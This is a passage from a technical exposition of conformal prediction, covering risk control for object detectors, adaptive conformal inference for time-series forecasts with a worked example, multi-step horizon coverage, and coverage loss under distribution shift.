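The standard rule handles only one setting, but a detector has three, and they depend on one another because a lower cut-off adds doubtful boxes whose edges and labels also need to be covered. Choosing the cut-off and then fitting the margin on the same images would normally invalidate the proof, since the cut-off already depends on those images. The method of Andéol and colleagues chooses the settings in sequence and still has a finite-sample guarantee, without a separate set of images for each step. It requires independent images from one distribution, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

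Andéol and colleagues report that their benchmark results support the guarantees and show trade-offs between them. For example, a guarantee on missed objects lowers the cut-off, so the detector returns more boxes on empty background. The guarantee also has a limit similar to beam search's. The proof assumes zero loss at the most cautious setting, but a detector that produced no candidate box for a pedestrian will miss that pedestrian at every cut-off. An average miss rate of 10% also allows the detector to miss every pedestrian in an image.

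Rozenfeld and Laufer Goldshtein solve a similar problem, using microphones to locate an unknown number of speakers in a room. Their method limits the risk of missing a speaker and the risk that a predicted region doesn't contain the speaker's true position, while discouraging false detections.

### Forecasts and the order of time

Time order breaks exchangeability. If a forecaster's errors are larger in July than in spring, a threshold calibrated on spring data is too low for July. Recalibration had the same problem in the November 2026 study of 14 foundation models, where it removed much less error when fitted on the earliest windows than when fitted on random ones.

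Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed correcting the error rate after every outcome. The forecaster still wants an error rate of α but uses α_t on day t, and updates it by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the correction. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next interval. The table shows three days with α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and the 99 latest errors as the calibration set.

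| Day | α_t | Interval requested | Threshold | Outcome | Next α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | 90th smallest error | outside | 0.100 − 0.045 = 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | 95th smallest error | outside | 0.055 − 0.045 = 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | 99th smallest error | inside | 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.015 |

Each miss lowers α_t by nine times as much as a hit raises it, so the changes cancel out when one outcome in ten falls outside its interval. If day 4 were another miss, α_t would drop below zero and the next interval would include every possible value.

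The method guarantees long-run coverage without any assumption about the data. Adding up the updates over T days gives

share of misses − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

α_t can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. When α_t is below 0, the interval includes every possible value, so the next outcome is a hit and α_t rises. When α_t is above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and α_t falls. In the example, the share of misses over 1,000 days is therefore at most 10.3%, whatever happens to demand.

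Long-run coverage alone is a weak guarantee, because a forecaster who gives an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth also has 90% coverage. A tester should also report the interval score, or at least the width and the coverage in each season. A large γ makes the intervals adapt quickly to a heat wave but also makes their widths fluctuate. When a forecast covers the next 48 hours, the outcome for the last hour is known only two days later, so the correction for that hour always lags by two days.

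### Ensembles and foundation models

A calibration set uses up data that could have trained the forecaster, which is a problem when the series is short. Xu and Xie (2021), in *Conformal prediction interval for dynamic time-series*, avoid this with an ensemble. They train many models on random samples of the history. For each past day, they average only the models that didn't train on that day and record the error of this average. With 30 models, each average typically includes about 11. The interval for tomorrow is the ensemble's forecast plus or minus a quantile of the recorded errors. Each new error then replaces the oldest one, so the intervals adapt without retraining. The guarantee is only approximate, and it requires the errors' behavior to be fairly stable over time.

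A time-series foundation model can forecast a user's series without training on it, so every past forecast can serve as a calibration case. This helps when a shop, for example, has only a year of sales data. The advantage disappears if the model's pretraining data included that series, because past errors would then be smaller than future ones and the intervals would be too narrow. A user can lower this risk by calibrating only on data from after the model's release.

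Using one conformal threshold for all 48 hours, like using a single recalibration map, can leave errors that differ from hour to hour. Separate thresholds for each hour avoid this, but each is estimated from less data.

### Covering a whole horizon

If each interval in an hourly forecast for a day has 90% coverage and the errors are independent, all 24 intervals will contain their outcomes only 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of the time. The method in *Conformal Time-series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) guarantees coverage of the whole path by dividing the allowed error rate among the steps, as the Bonferroni correction does for the edges of a box. For 90% coverage over 24 steps, each step gets an error rate of 0.1/24, or about 0.4%.

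The calibration cases here are whole series, such as the records of many patients. These can be exchangeable even though the hours within each record aren't. Someone with a single long series has to cut it into windows, which are exchangeable only if the distribution of the series doesn't change over time.

The table shows what splitting a 10% budget costs when errors are Gaussian.

| Values covered together | Margin, in standard deviations | Margin relative to one value | Calibration cases needed |
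|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one forecast) | 1.64 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 (the edges of a box) | 2.24 | 1.36 | 39 |
| 24 (an hourly forecast for a day) | 2.87 | 1.74 | 239 |

Covering 24 values takes a margin only 74% wider than covering one. Nearly all of that width is needed if the errors are independent, but if the errors at all 24 hours rise and fall together, the original margin of 1.64 would have been enough. As with boxes, the forecaster can divide each step's error by its typical size and score each calibration path by its largest scaled error. The threshold then reflects how closely the errors at different steps are related, and 9 paths are enough in principle, though far too few for a stable result.

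Sets of transcripts grow much less predictably than the margins around boxes or forecasts, which widen smoothly. A transcript set has to add whole candidates, and many wrong ones can rank between the top candidate and the correct one. A 90% guarantee can be practical for a box or a forecast, but it may be unattainable for a transcript at any set size if the beam search has discarded the correct candidate.

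### When the data change

When the data distribution shifts, a fixed threshold can lose its coverage guarantee without any visible sign. If Gaussian errors become 50% larger after calibration, 90% intervals contain only 73% of outcomes, and if the errors double, only 59%. Scores that account for the model's uncertainty reduce the loss of coverage, because the sets grow as that uncertainty rises. They don't help when the model makes new mistakes with high confidence, as Whisper does in heavy noise.

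Forecasters are best placed to adjust when conditions change, since tomorrow's demand will show whether today's interval was right. Adaptive conformal inference depends on this feedback. A speech recogniser or a car's object detector gets it only if someone transcribes the recording or labels the image, so its operator has to collect new calibration data from each new setting. Ernez and colleagues wanted an on-board recogniser to keep track of air traffic control instructions for pilots, but they calibrated on clean audiobooks and left radio recordings for later. Noisy radio speech would probably make the old threshold too strict and also cause the beam search to miss more of the true transcripts. New calibration data can correct the threshold, but recovering the missed transcripts requires a better recogniser or a wider search.
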